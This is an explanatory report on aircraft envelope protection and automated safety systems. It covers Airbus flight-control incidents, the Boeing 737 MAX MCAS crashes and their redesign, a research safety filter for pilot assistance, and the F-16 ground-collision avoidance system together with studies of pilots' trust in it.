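Airbus has since tried to narrow the gap between the two laws. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a limit on nose-up pitch that stays active in alternate law when the slats and flaps are retracted. The maximum angle depends on altitude and on whether the pilot keeps pulling back on the stick or leaves it centered. The limit delays a stall, but a stall is still possible. For bank angle, Airbus instead added a "BANK BANK" warning, which sounds beyond 45° when the hard limit is off. Updating the fleet takes years. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that 20 percent of A320s and no A330s had the new pitch limit.

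### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors outvote a right one

Dropping out of normal law works only if the computers detect that the data are bad. They failed to do so on November 5, 2014, on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. German accident investigators found that two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow, froze at nearly the same angle about eight minutes after takeoff (BFU, 2015).

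The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. This protected against one faulty sensor, but two faulty sensors with similar readings could make the computers reject the working one. For example, if two frozen vanes read 4.5° and the working one reads 1.5°, the average is 3.5°. The working vane is 2° from the average and the frozen ones are only 1° from it, so the computers would reject the working vane first.

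The frozen reading of 4.5° did no harm at first. But AlphaProt, the angle at which the stall protection activates, falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and during the climb it dropped to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection immediately lowered the nose, although the aircraft was not stalling. It kept lowering the nose because the frozen vane could not register the change in angle.

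The co-pilot pulled the stick back as far as three quarters of the way, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over about 45 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, pulled the stick fully back and leveled the aircraft. It had fallen from about 31,000 to 27,000 feet, and nobody was hurt.

Pulling helped because the stick could still command an angle above the frozen reading. With AlphaProt at 4.2° and AlphaMax at 5.8°, and assuming the commanded angle rises in proportion to the pull, moving the stick back about a fifth of its travel commands 4.5° and stops the nose from dropping. As the aircraft sped up, both thresholds fell and the necessary pull grew to about two thirds of the stick's travel. If AlphaMax had fallen below 4.5°, even a full pull would not have been enough. Airbus later warned airlines of this possibility.

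The commander had to keep pulling for most of the next hour. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians. They first switched off the unit connected to the third vane, which changed nothing because the computers had already rejected that vane, although it was the working one. The technicians then worked out that the other two vanes were probably frozen. When the crew switched off the unit connected to one of them, the aircraft went into alternate law, the protection stopped, and the autopilot worked again.

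The pilots could override a hard limit, but they needed 55 minutes and help from the ground to find out how. In December 2014, Airbus issued a procedure for switching off two of the three units, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it mandatory. A crew that recognizes the problem can now override the limit much faster.

Besides making the computers react to a stall that does not exist, frozen vanes can keep them from preventing a real one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, two vanes on an A320 froze at cruising altitude during a 2008 test flight near Perpignan because water had been left in the sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier. Later, at low altitude, the crew slowed down to check that the protection would act. The frozen vanes still showed a safe angle, so the protection did not act, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven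 people on board.

### Qantas 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas Flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on October 7, 2008, when one of its three air data units began sending false readings in brief spikes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The other two units worked normally throughout.

The flight computers usually averaged the readings from the first two angle-of-attack sensors. If one of those readings differed sharply from those of the other two sensors, the computers used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the stored value, they could use the false reading.

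When this happened, the computers reacted as if the aircraft had suddenly pitched up towards a stall. The angle-of-attack protection and another function, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, both pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back, at first without effect. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and then the aircraft responded. It had lost 650 feet, and the crew climbed back to 37,000 feet. In a second, milder dive less than three minutes later, the aircraft lost about 400 feet. The crew landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first dive.

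The dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Most unrestrained people hit the ceiling, and at least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. Lufthansa 1829 lost over six times as much altitude as this aircraft did in its first dive, but nobody was injured, so altitude lost is a poor measure of the harm a false intervention does. A sudden intervention can hurt people before any pilot can react.

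The ATSB knew of no other dive caused by this flaw in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. None of the reviews, simulations and tests during development had caught it. Airbus redesigned the calculation, which fixed this failure. The redesign did not help on Flight 1829 six years later, because the frozen vanes sent steady, plausible readings instead of spikes.

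Hard limits make bad data more dangerous because the computers enforce a mistaken limit as forcefully as a correct one. With a soft limit like the 777's, a false reading would make the control column harder to move, but the pilot could still move it. This advantage depends on the design of the particular function, not on the manufacturer. On the Boeing 737 MAX, covered in the next section, a false reading caused the software to move the horizontal stabilizer in the tail.

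### JetBlue 1230 and the fleet-wide fix

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down without a command from the crew. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA, the French investigation agency, reported in its early notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the dive probably happened as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the elevators and ailerons.

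Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines that L104, a recent version of the ELAC software, left the computer vulnerable to solar flares, which could cause the elevators to move and, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. In *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus instructed them to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The change took about three hours on each aircraft. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 jets were affected. Three days later, fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

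No investigator has found that envelope protection caused the dive. The autopilot stayed on throughout, which counts against a false intervention like the one on the Lufthansa flight. On this family of aircraft, angle-of-attack protection takes over only after the autopilot disconnects, which happens when the measured angle of attack rises more than 1° above AlphaProt. A corrupted elevator command would explain the dive without any protection being involved. The cause is still not settled. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and kept the ban on L104.

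There is an indirect connection, however. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) explains that the company developed L104 to keep protections working after more kinds of failure. L104 added the pitch limit in alternate law, and it kept the normal protections, possibly with reduced effect, after a loss of yaw damping, the function that steadies the aircraft's nose from side to side. Aircraft that returned to L103+ lost these improvements. In EASA's account, L104 had also introduced a new susceptibility into a computer that carries out the pilot's ordinary commands as well as the protections.

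### Fewer losses of control

Accident reports are a biased sample because when a protection works, there is usually nothing to investigate. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes one exception, an Air France A321 approaching Paris in July 2012. The crew did not notice the speed falling before the angle-of-attack protection activated, and the aircraft was unharmed. Nobody can tell from one such flight whether the crew would have caught the problem in time without the protection.

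Airbus credits envelope protection with a 90 percent reduction in loss-of-control events between the third generation of jets, which had electronic displays and flight management computers, and the fourth, which added fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. A reduction this large is good evidence that the newer aircraft are safer, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from envelope protection. Airbus lists three barriers against loss of control on fourth-generation jets: automatic flight, the crew's awareness of their situation, and envelope protection. The newer aircraft may also fly for different airlines, on different routes and with better-trained crews.

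The protections' contribution depends on how many accidents these other changes prevented. If the other changes had prevented half of the accidents, the protections would have had to prevent 80 percent of the rest to bring the total reduction to 90 percent. They would have had to prevent only half of the rest if the other changes had prevented 80 percent. Either would be a substantial benefit, but the published comparison cannot distinguish between the two cases.

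It also cannot settle the dispute between Airbus and Boeing, because the fly-by-wire jets with protection include the 777 and 787, which have soft limits. Comparing hard and soft limits within that generation would be more informative, but loss-of-control accidents are now so rare that a few crashes could reverse the result. In SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022), the industry recommends that new aircraft include protection against low speed and excessive bank "using hard or soft limits".

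## The Boeing 737 MAX: intervention on a false reading

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On each flight, one sensor gave a false angle of attack, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The pilots could stop MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, so it was not a hard limit, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

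### What MCAS was for

A 737 pilot can raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal tail. The pilot can also tilt the whole horizontal tail, called the stabilizer. This is called trimming, and it saves the pilot from having to pull or push steadily to hold the nose in place. Pilots can trim with switches on each control wheel, which run an electric motor, or by turning hand wheels between the seats.

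KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, explains that MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down at high angles of attack when the flaps were retracted. This made the column harder to pull as the angle rose and reduced the nose's tendency to pitch up. Creedy's *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (2019) explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

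People disagree about whether MCAS counts as stall protection. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* calls it an "anti-stall system", and MCAS lowers the nose, which moves an aircraft away from a stall. But unlike the A320's protection, MCAS set no maximum angle of attack. KNKT classes it as an aid to pitch stability and describes the stall warning, which shakes the control column, as a separate system. On this view, an aircraft without MCAS loses some of its usual feel in a rare maneuver but no barrier against stalling.

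### How it worked in 2018

1. One of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran MCAS on each flight, and the two took turns. The computer in charge used only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side.
2. MCAS became active if the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
3. It tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27° per second, by up to 2.5°. The full movement took about nine seconds.
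4. When the measured angle fell below a second threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
5. If a pilot used the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped immediately. Five seconds after the pilot's last input, it reset. If the measured angle was still too high, it began again at step 3.

This works if the angle really is too high, because lowering the nose reduces it. If the sensor is stuck, as on Lufthansa 1829, the measured angle never falls, however far the nose drops. Only a pilot's trim input could then reset MCAS, so each activation after the first followed from the pilot's correction.

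According to KNKT, the design assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. Suppose a pilot restores only 1.5° of each 2.5° movement. After three activations, the stabilizer is 3° further nose-down than at the start, and the pilot has to pull much harder to keep the nose up.

Boeing also disabled a familiar way to stop the trim motor. On other 737s, pulling the column back prevents the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing turned this feature off whenever MCAS was active. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report* (2020), on the Ethiopian crash, treats nose-down trim while the pilot is pulling back as a sign of MCAS, because nothing else on the aircraft could cause it.

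### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21° too high. An engineer had installed the sensor the day before, and the test after installation had not revealed the error. MCAS had already activated repeatedly on the previous flight. The crew on that flight disconnected the trim motor with two cut-out switches beside the thrust levers and completed the flight. Afterwards they reported some faults, but not the shaking control column or their use of the switches.

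On Flight 610, the captain's column started shaking at takeoff and kept shaking for most of the flight. The false angle also corrupted the speed and altitude on his display. MCAS first activated when the flaps finished retracting, and ran for about ten seconds. The captain then had the flaps extended, which disabled MCAS for nearly three minutes. The crew could not have known this, because neither the aircraft's manual nor their training covered the system. When the crew retracted the flaps again, with no recorded discussion, MCAS resumed.

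It activated 21 times in the next five minutes or so. The captain trimmed the nose up after each activation, usually for three to seven seconds, and mostly kept the stabilizer between 5 and 6 units. (A unit is about one degree, and lower numbers are more nose-down.) Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, read it out, and answered air traffic control.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed too, but not for long enough. The table shows the last four complete activations.

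| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trims down | First officer trims up | Lowest stabilizer position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | not given |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

By the last of these, the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

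The captain's corrections show that a pilot could keep the aircraft level without knowing what was moving the stabilizer. But he had to keep making them, and the aircraft crashed about a minute after he stopped.

### Ethiopian 302

After the first crash, Boeing and regulators told airlines about MCAS and how to counteract it. Pilots received these instructions but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

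The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the sequence. Shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right one showed about 15°. The main events then took less than four minutes:

1. At 5:40:00, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS ran for nine seconds. It moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units, and the captain had to pull with about 90 pounds of force. He then trimmed up for two seconds, to 2.3 units.
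2. At 5:40:22, MCAS activated again. After about six seconds, the captain began to trim against it, and kept trimming for nine seconds. This brought the stabilizer back only to 2.3 units.
3. At about 5:40:38, the first officer suggested the cut-out switches and the captain agreed. Five seconds later, MCAS commanded more nose-down trim, but the stabilizer did not move.
4. At 5:41:47, the first officer tried to trim with the hand wheel and found that it was not working.
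5. At about 5:43:11, the crew reconnected the trim motor and made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds after the second, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1 unit. The aircraft dived, and the recording ended 23 seconds after this last activation began. All 157 people on board died.

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim and left the stabilizer where it was. The crew therefore had to pull with an average of 94 pounds of force for about two and a half minutes to hold the nose up. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and dropped when only one did.

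In principle, the crew could have corrected the trim with the hand wheel. Investigators calculated that this would have taken about 40 turns, each needing a force of 42 to 53 pounds, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The aircraft's speed of about 340 knots and the crew's pull on the column both increased the load on the wheel. In simulator tests reported by FlightGlobal, pilots could not turn the wheel above 220 knots with the stabilizer in that position.

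Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian report names MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force. The French agency BEA blamed the crew for using the electric trim too little and not reducing thrust, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. Investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB thinks a bird probably knocked off its vane, whereas the Ethiopian report emphasizes earlier electrical faults.

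The flight data partly support the criticism of the crew. Nine seconds of trimming had undone about 1.9° of movement, or roughly 0.2° per second. At that rate, about 11 more seconds of trimming before using the cut-out switches would have returned the stabilizer to 4.6 units, and MCAS could not run while the captain held the trim switch. But the crew had only 38 seconds between the first activation and the cut-out, with a shaking column, a terrain warning and false readings on the captain's display. To recover, they had to trim the stabilizer back and then use the cut-out switches. Using the switches without first finishing the trimming left them with a stabilizer they could not move.

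### A hazard assessment that assumed quick pilots

Boeing rated unintended stabilizer movement by MCAS as a "Major" failure in normal flight, which required less rigorous analysis than a more severe rating would have. As development continued, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its maximum stabilizer movement to 2.5°, according to KNKT's conclusions as quoted by AirInsight. AirlineRatings adds that, because of the low rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5° movement or repeated activations in a simulator.

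The rating assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. NDTV reports that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds. At 0.27° per second, MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.8° in three seconds and 2.2° in eight. An eight-second response therefore allowed nearly the full movement, which Boeing had not tested.

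The assumption also left out the failure's effect on the pilots' response. The false angle-of-attack reading that activated MCAS also shook the control column, set off warnings and made the two pilots' instruments disagree, which made the failure harder to recognize. The NTSB found that the assumptions used to certify the MAX did not match what crews experience when they face several alarms at once.

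### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing set out three changes to MCAS in October 2019, while it was still seeking regulators' approval. Each corresponds to a failure in the accidents:

| What went wrong | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS. | MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree. |
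| MCAS started again after each correction. | It activates only once in response to a false angle. |
| The pilots could not hold the nose up by pulling. | Its movement is limited, so that the column can always overcome it. |

The first change alone would have prevented both accidents, since the sensors differed by about 21° on the Lion Air flight and by up to 59° on the Ethiopian one. The other two matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, as when two vanes froze on Lufthansa 1829. MCAS could then still lower the nose once, but the pilots could hold it up with the column and trim the aircraft without triggering MCAS again.

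Turning MCAS off when the sensors disagree is reasonable because the aircraft rarely needs it. The same rule would be riskier for a system that pilots depend on to prevent stalls, as Air France 447 showed.

Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A US law passed in December 2022 further requires the MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which calculates an additional value from other measurements, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. The FAA may accept an equivalent instead. Newly built aircraft must comply from one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the longest version of the MAX, and aircraft already in service from three years after. Being able to shut off false warnings would have helped both crews, whose control columns shook for most of the flight.

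### Limits that move with the fault

MCAS responded to the angle of attack and did not account for the pilots' workload. Some newer assistants measure workload, which can cause a different kind of repeated intervention. If an assistant gives more help when the pilot works harder, and a fault makes it push the wrong way, the pilot works harder to oppose it and the assistant pushes harder in response.

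*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, which uses the 737 MAX as its motivating example, finds a related weakness in the same researchers' earlier safety filter. That filter reduced the automation's help whenever the pilot's workload would otherwise leave a permitted range, but it calculated the range from the assisted flight. When a faulty assistant changed the flight, the range changed with it, so the filter kept letting the faulty commands through.

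The paper defines workload as

w = y² + (rate of change of y)²,

where y is the pilot's command. A pilot who holds a steady command of 0.1 radians has a workload of 0.01. If the command is passing through 0.1 at 0.3 radians per second, the workload is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This measures how far and how fast the pilot moves the controls, which may differ from how hard the flight feels.

The new filter runs a simulation alongside the real flight. In the simulation, a model pilot flies the same task from the same starting point with no assistance. A faulty assistant cannot affect this simulated flight, so the filter uses it to set three conditions:

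1. The real flight must stay close to the simulated one. The filter measures the gap as a weighted sum of differences in speed, angle, rate of turn and the pilot's response.
2. The pilot's workload must not rise too far above the simulated pilot's.
3. It must not fall too far below it either, because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of what the aircraft is doing.

The filter then chooses the command that satisfies all three conditions and is closest to the automation's command. It does this using control barrier functions, which limit how quickly each margin may shrink. The permitted range of workload depends on M, a limit on how much the workload calculations for the two flights can differ while the first condition holds. If M is steady, the range extends M/γ on either side of the simulated workload, where γ is a setting. For example, with M = 0.1 and γ = 5, a simulated workload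 of 0.05 gives a range from 0.03 to 0.07. A tighter limit on the gap between the flights makes M smaller and narrows the range.

### Why switching off is always allowed

Zero assistance is always an acceptable command under this filter. The aircraft receives the sum of the pilot's and the automation's commands, so the pilot flies alone when the automation's command is zero.

The proof assumes that a trained pilot can fly the aircraft stably without help. When the assistance is off, the real and simulated flights follow the same equations and the weighted gap between them cannot grow, so the first condition still holds. The workload conditions also hold, because the range is already wide enough to cover any mismatch the gap allows.

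The human is the fallback here, unlike in the braking filter described earlier, which takes over because doing nothing could be fatal. The guarantee therefore depends on the pilot's ability to fly the aircraft in whatever state the automation leaves it. On Ethiopian 302, the cut-out switches stopped the automation, but the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had put it, and the pilots could not recover by hand. In the paper's model, by contrast, the automation's command disappears as soon as the automation stops. To make switching off a safe option for a system like MCAS, a designer would also have to limit how far the stabilizer can move before the pilots switch the system off.

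### Four simulated faults

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated F-16 fighter flown by a model pilot that had to follow a changing pitch angle. The assistant, a copy of the model pilot, joined in after ten seconds. The researchers then gave the assistant four different faults. The table shows how much the root-mean-square tracking error changed compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without filter | With filter | Time the filter changed the command |
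|---|---|---|---|
| working normally | −30% | −13% | 58% |
| steadily growing error | +14% | +1% | 100% |
| frozen command | +8% | −0.5% | 100% |
| reversed | +62% | +11% | 67% |
| 35 times too strong | +77% | −13% | 97% |

The filter greatly reduced the harm from the worst faults. In the last case, where the assistance had made the aircraft unstable, the peak difference in workload compared with the pilot flying alone fell from 2.43 to 0.02. But the filter also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked normally, and even with the filter, a pilot with reversed assistance did 11 percent worse than one with no assistance.

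In the experiment, the faults were all in the assistant's commands, and the filter always had accurate data on the aircraft's state. On the 737 MAX, the false information came from a sensor. A filter that relied on the same sensor could miscalculate the gap between the real and simulated flights, so this method would still need something like Boeing's comparison of two sensors. The filter also needs the pilot's intended path, which the experiment supplied but a real pilot might change without warning.

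No human pilots took part. The pilot in the "real" flight followed the same equations as the one in the simulation, but a startled human pilot might not. If a crew takes eight seconds to respond and the model pilot takes less than one, the two flights will diverge even with the assistance off, and the proof that switching it off is always acceptable no longer applies.

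## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards only against hitting the ground, a danger that an airliner's limits don't take into account. It compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map. When almost no time is left to avoid the ground, it takes full control, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

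The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin spent about three decades developing the system, because fighter pilots often crash aircraft that are working normally. Such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some pilots pass out during a hard turn. Others lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. An unconscious pilot will miss a warning, and a disoriented or distracted pilot may miss it too.

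### Predicting the recovery

Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, describes how the F-16 system works:

1. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and velocity. The system sends out no radar signals of its own, since these could reveal the aircraft to an enemy.
2. Twelve times a second, a computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
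3. The computer scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, which gives ground heights at points about 90 m apart. It divides the area into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band.
4. If the predicted recovery would cut into this simplified terrain, or into a safety buffer above it, the flight controls begin the recovery.
5. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls 5 g. If it is banked at more than 90°, it starts rolling first, because pulling while upside down would drive it towards the ground. Otherwise it rolls and pulls together. At low speeds, where the wings cannot produce 5 g, the prediction assumes a weaker pull, down to 2 g.
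6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

This is a last-resort filter, and its fallback policy is a single maneuver, which it uses whatever the terrain looks like.

### Why avoiding collisions comes third

The developers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions with the ground. To avoid doing harm, the system may maneuver only if it is very unlikely to make things worse. Software monitors data quality and puts the system on standby if the position information degrades too far. To avoid impeding the pilot, the system must not begin a recovery while an alert pilot would still be comfortable waiting.

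This order of priorities would not suit a guide dog, which should refuse a command even when the risk is small, because waiting at a curb does little harm. In a jet, a sudden 5-g pull can ruin an attack, and one based on bad data could cause a crash. The pilot is also nearly always right, since most flights close to the ground are deliberate.

Pilots switch off systems that bother them, which is another reason for the order. Suplisson cites an earlier US Navy ground-warning system that gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots commonly disabled it before takeoff. If a design could prevent 98 percent of ground collisions but half the pilots turned it off, it would prevent only about 49 percent. A design that could prevent 80 percent would do better if pilots left it on.

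Meeting the second requirement has sometimes reduced the system's protection. In early tests, the map scan treated canyon walls as ground in the aircraft's path, so pilots could not fly as low as they wanted. The developers made the program detect deliberate low flying and scan a narrower strip. This reduced unwanted recoveries but made the system less likely to prevent a real collision.

### Measuring nuisance

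Engineers ran flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California in 1997 to find out when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards the ground and pressed a switch that started the recovery, so the aircraft pulled up in the same way whoever was flying. Each pilot repeated the run at lower and lower heights for as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after every recovery. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the ratings helped to show whether the pilot had pressed the switch earlier or later than intended.

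For each recovery, the engineers calculated the time available, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground with the same maneuver. Pilots could regard the system as a nuisance if it took over with more than 1.5 seconds left, so the developers designed it to act only when less than that remains.

Earlier systems had used height above the ground to set the threshold. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, argues that time is a better measure because it already allows for the aircraft's speed and dive angle. The pull-out formula used earlier for China Airlines 006 can be extended to shallower dives. For an aircraft at a constant speed v, with dive angle θ and load factor n, the height lost is

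(v²/g) × ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1)).

The table applies this to an aircraft flying at 250 m/s with its wings level and pulling 5 g. It leaves out the safety buffer and the short time the aircraft takes to reach 5 g.

| Dive angle | Height needed to pull out | Height when 1.5 seconds remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 80 feet | 290 feet |
| 30° | 690 feet | 1,300 feet |
| 60° | 2,460 feet | 3,530 feet |

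A system that always took control at 1,300 feet would do so at about the right time in the 30° dive, more than eight seconds earlier than necessary in the 10° dive, and far too late in the 60° dive.

The recovery also has to be aggressive. At 2 g, pulling out of the 30° dive takes about 2,600 feet instead of 690, so a gentle system would have to take over while the pilot still had plenty of time to pull up, just as a car filter has to step in earlier when the brakes are weak.

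The 1.5-second threshold comes from test pilots who knew they were diving at the ground and were concentrating on it. Pilots leave themselves more room in turbulence or poor visibility, according to Lyons and colleagues, and less experienced pilots probably do too. If so, they would pull up earlier than the test pilots did, and the system would be even less likely to interfere.

Lyons and colleagues also state that the timing criterion is the same for all aircraft when the recovery uses much of the aircraft's capability. Suplisson is more cautious and says engineers would need to repeat the flight tests for each type of heavy aircraft.

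### Flight tests

The system first saved an aircraft, a research F-16, in 1995. An undetected fault made an automatic bombing program start a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. The collision system took over at 420 feet, with the aircraft banked at 115° and diving at 13°, and leveled it out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second later than the system. The bombing program was rolling the aircraft at 120° per second, so in that time the bank would have reached about 175°, almost upside down. Engineers calculated that the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet because of this delay, putting the bottom of the recovery 185 feet below the ground.

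The main test program for the version now in service ended in 2010, after 103 flights, 141 flight hours and 1,670 automatic recoveries. The crews built up to the dangerous cases gradually. Under Skoog's plan, they had at least four seconds of available time on the first runs over smooth terrain. For runs that imitated past accidents, they worked down to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, and stopped sooner if they became uncomfortable.

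On the last flight, the aircraft also flew low over the desert and through the Sierra Nevada to test whether the system would take control unnecessarily. An engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering an unwanted recovery, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010).

The developers divided past F-16 ground collisions into nine categories and flew 48 test flights to cover them. They concluded that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98 percent of those accidents. This figure is their judgment about known accidents, not a success rate from service, where the system may be on standby or the pilot may have switched it off.

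### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

The system's first save came during a strafing attack in Syria. It also saved a student pilot who lost consciousness during a high-speed maneuver while training in Arizona. The student woke during the recovery and pulled up harder than the system was. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student, who came from an allied country, later visited the test squadron.

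Nobody can be certain that a pilot would have crashed without the system, but earlier accidents allow a rough check. Suplisson lists 17 F-16s and 14 pilots lost from 2000 to 2013 in accidents that the system could have prevented, or about 1.2 aircraft a year, counting only aircraft that could have carried it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* reports 10 aircraft saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. At the earlier rate, the Air Force would have lost about seven aircraft over the period of those saves.

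The two figures are close enough to suggest that most of the saves are real. The difference could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that a few of the pilots would have pulled up in time, or that pilots now take more risks.

Some F-16s have crashed since 2014 for reasons the system could not have dealt with:

- **No system on board.** Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a fatal crash that happened when the Air Force had only begun to retrofit its fleet.
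- **Collisions with other aircraft.** These account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, and the map shows only the ground.
- **An aircraft that cannot fly.** An F-16 crashed in Michigan in September 2026, and radio traffic pointed to a possible bird strike, as Greet (2026), in *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*, reports. The pilot ejected. A pull-up needs a working aircraft, so the developers count only crashes of fully functioning aircraft, with the landing gear up, as preventable.

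### The off switch and pilots' trust

Pilots can override a recovery or switch the system off, so it is less absolute than an A320's limits. An unconscious pilot cannot override a recovery, but the system saves lives only if pilots trust it enough to leave it on.

Lyons and colleagues studied this trust among 15 test pilots at Edwards who had extensive experience with the system. The pilots filled in an online survey and then gave interviews lasting 20 to 60 minutes, which the researchers searched for common themes. Four things raised the pilots' trust:

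- The system rarely stepped in when it wasn't needed. This mattered most.
- The pilots had seen it work reliably in tests.
- Two arrowheads on the head-up display move together as a recovery approaches, so pilots can anticipate it.
- The roll and 5-g pull is what pilots learn to do themselves.

The pilots had worried most that an automatic system would interfere with their missions. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots could trust the system too much. A pilot could use the arrowheads to judge how much lower they can fly, which would turn a safety system into a combat aid and use up the margin it provides.

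Fifteen interviews can reveal reasons for trusting a system but are too few to show how common each reason is. Test pilots also know the system far better than most pilots do. Two of the study's authors worked at NASA and the Edwards test force, where the system was developed and tested.

A larger study followed in ordinary squadrons. According to Air Force slides published by the National Academies, it ran from 2015 to 2018 and interviewed or surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of interviews. Pilots generally trusted the system, and its record of saving lives strengthened that trust. The interviews also suggested that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly, which supports the earlier warning about misuse.

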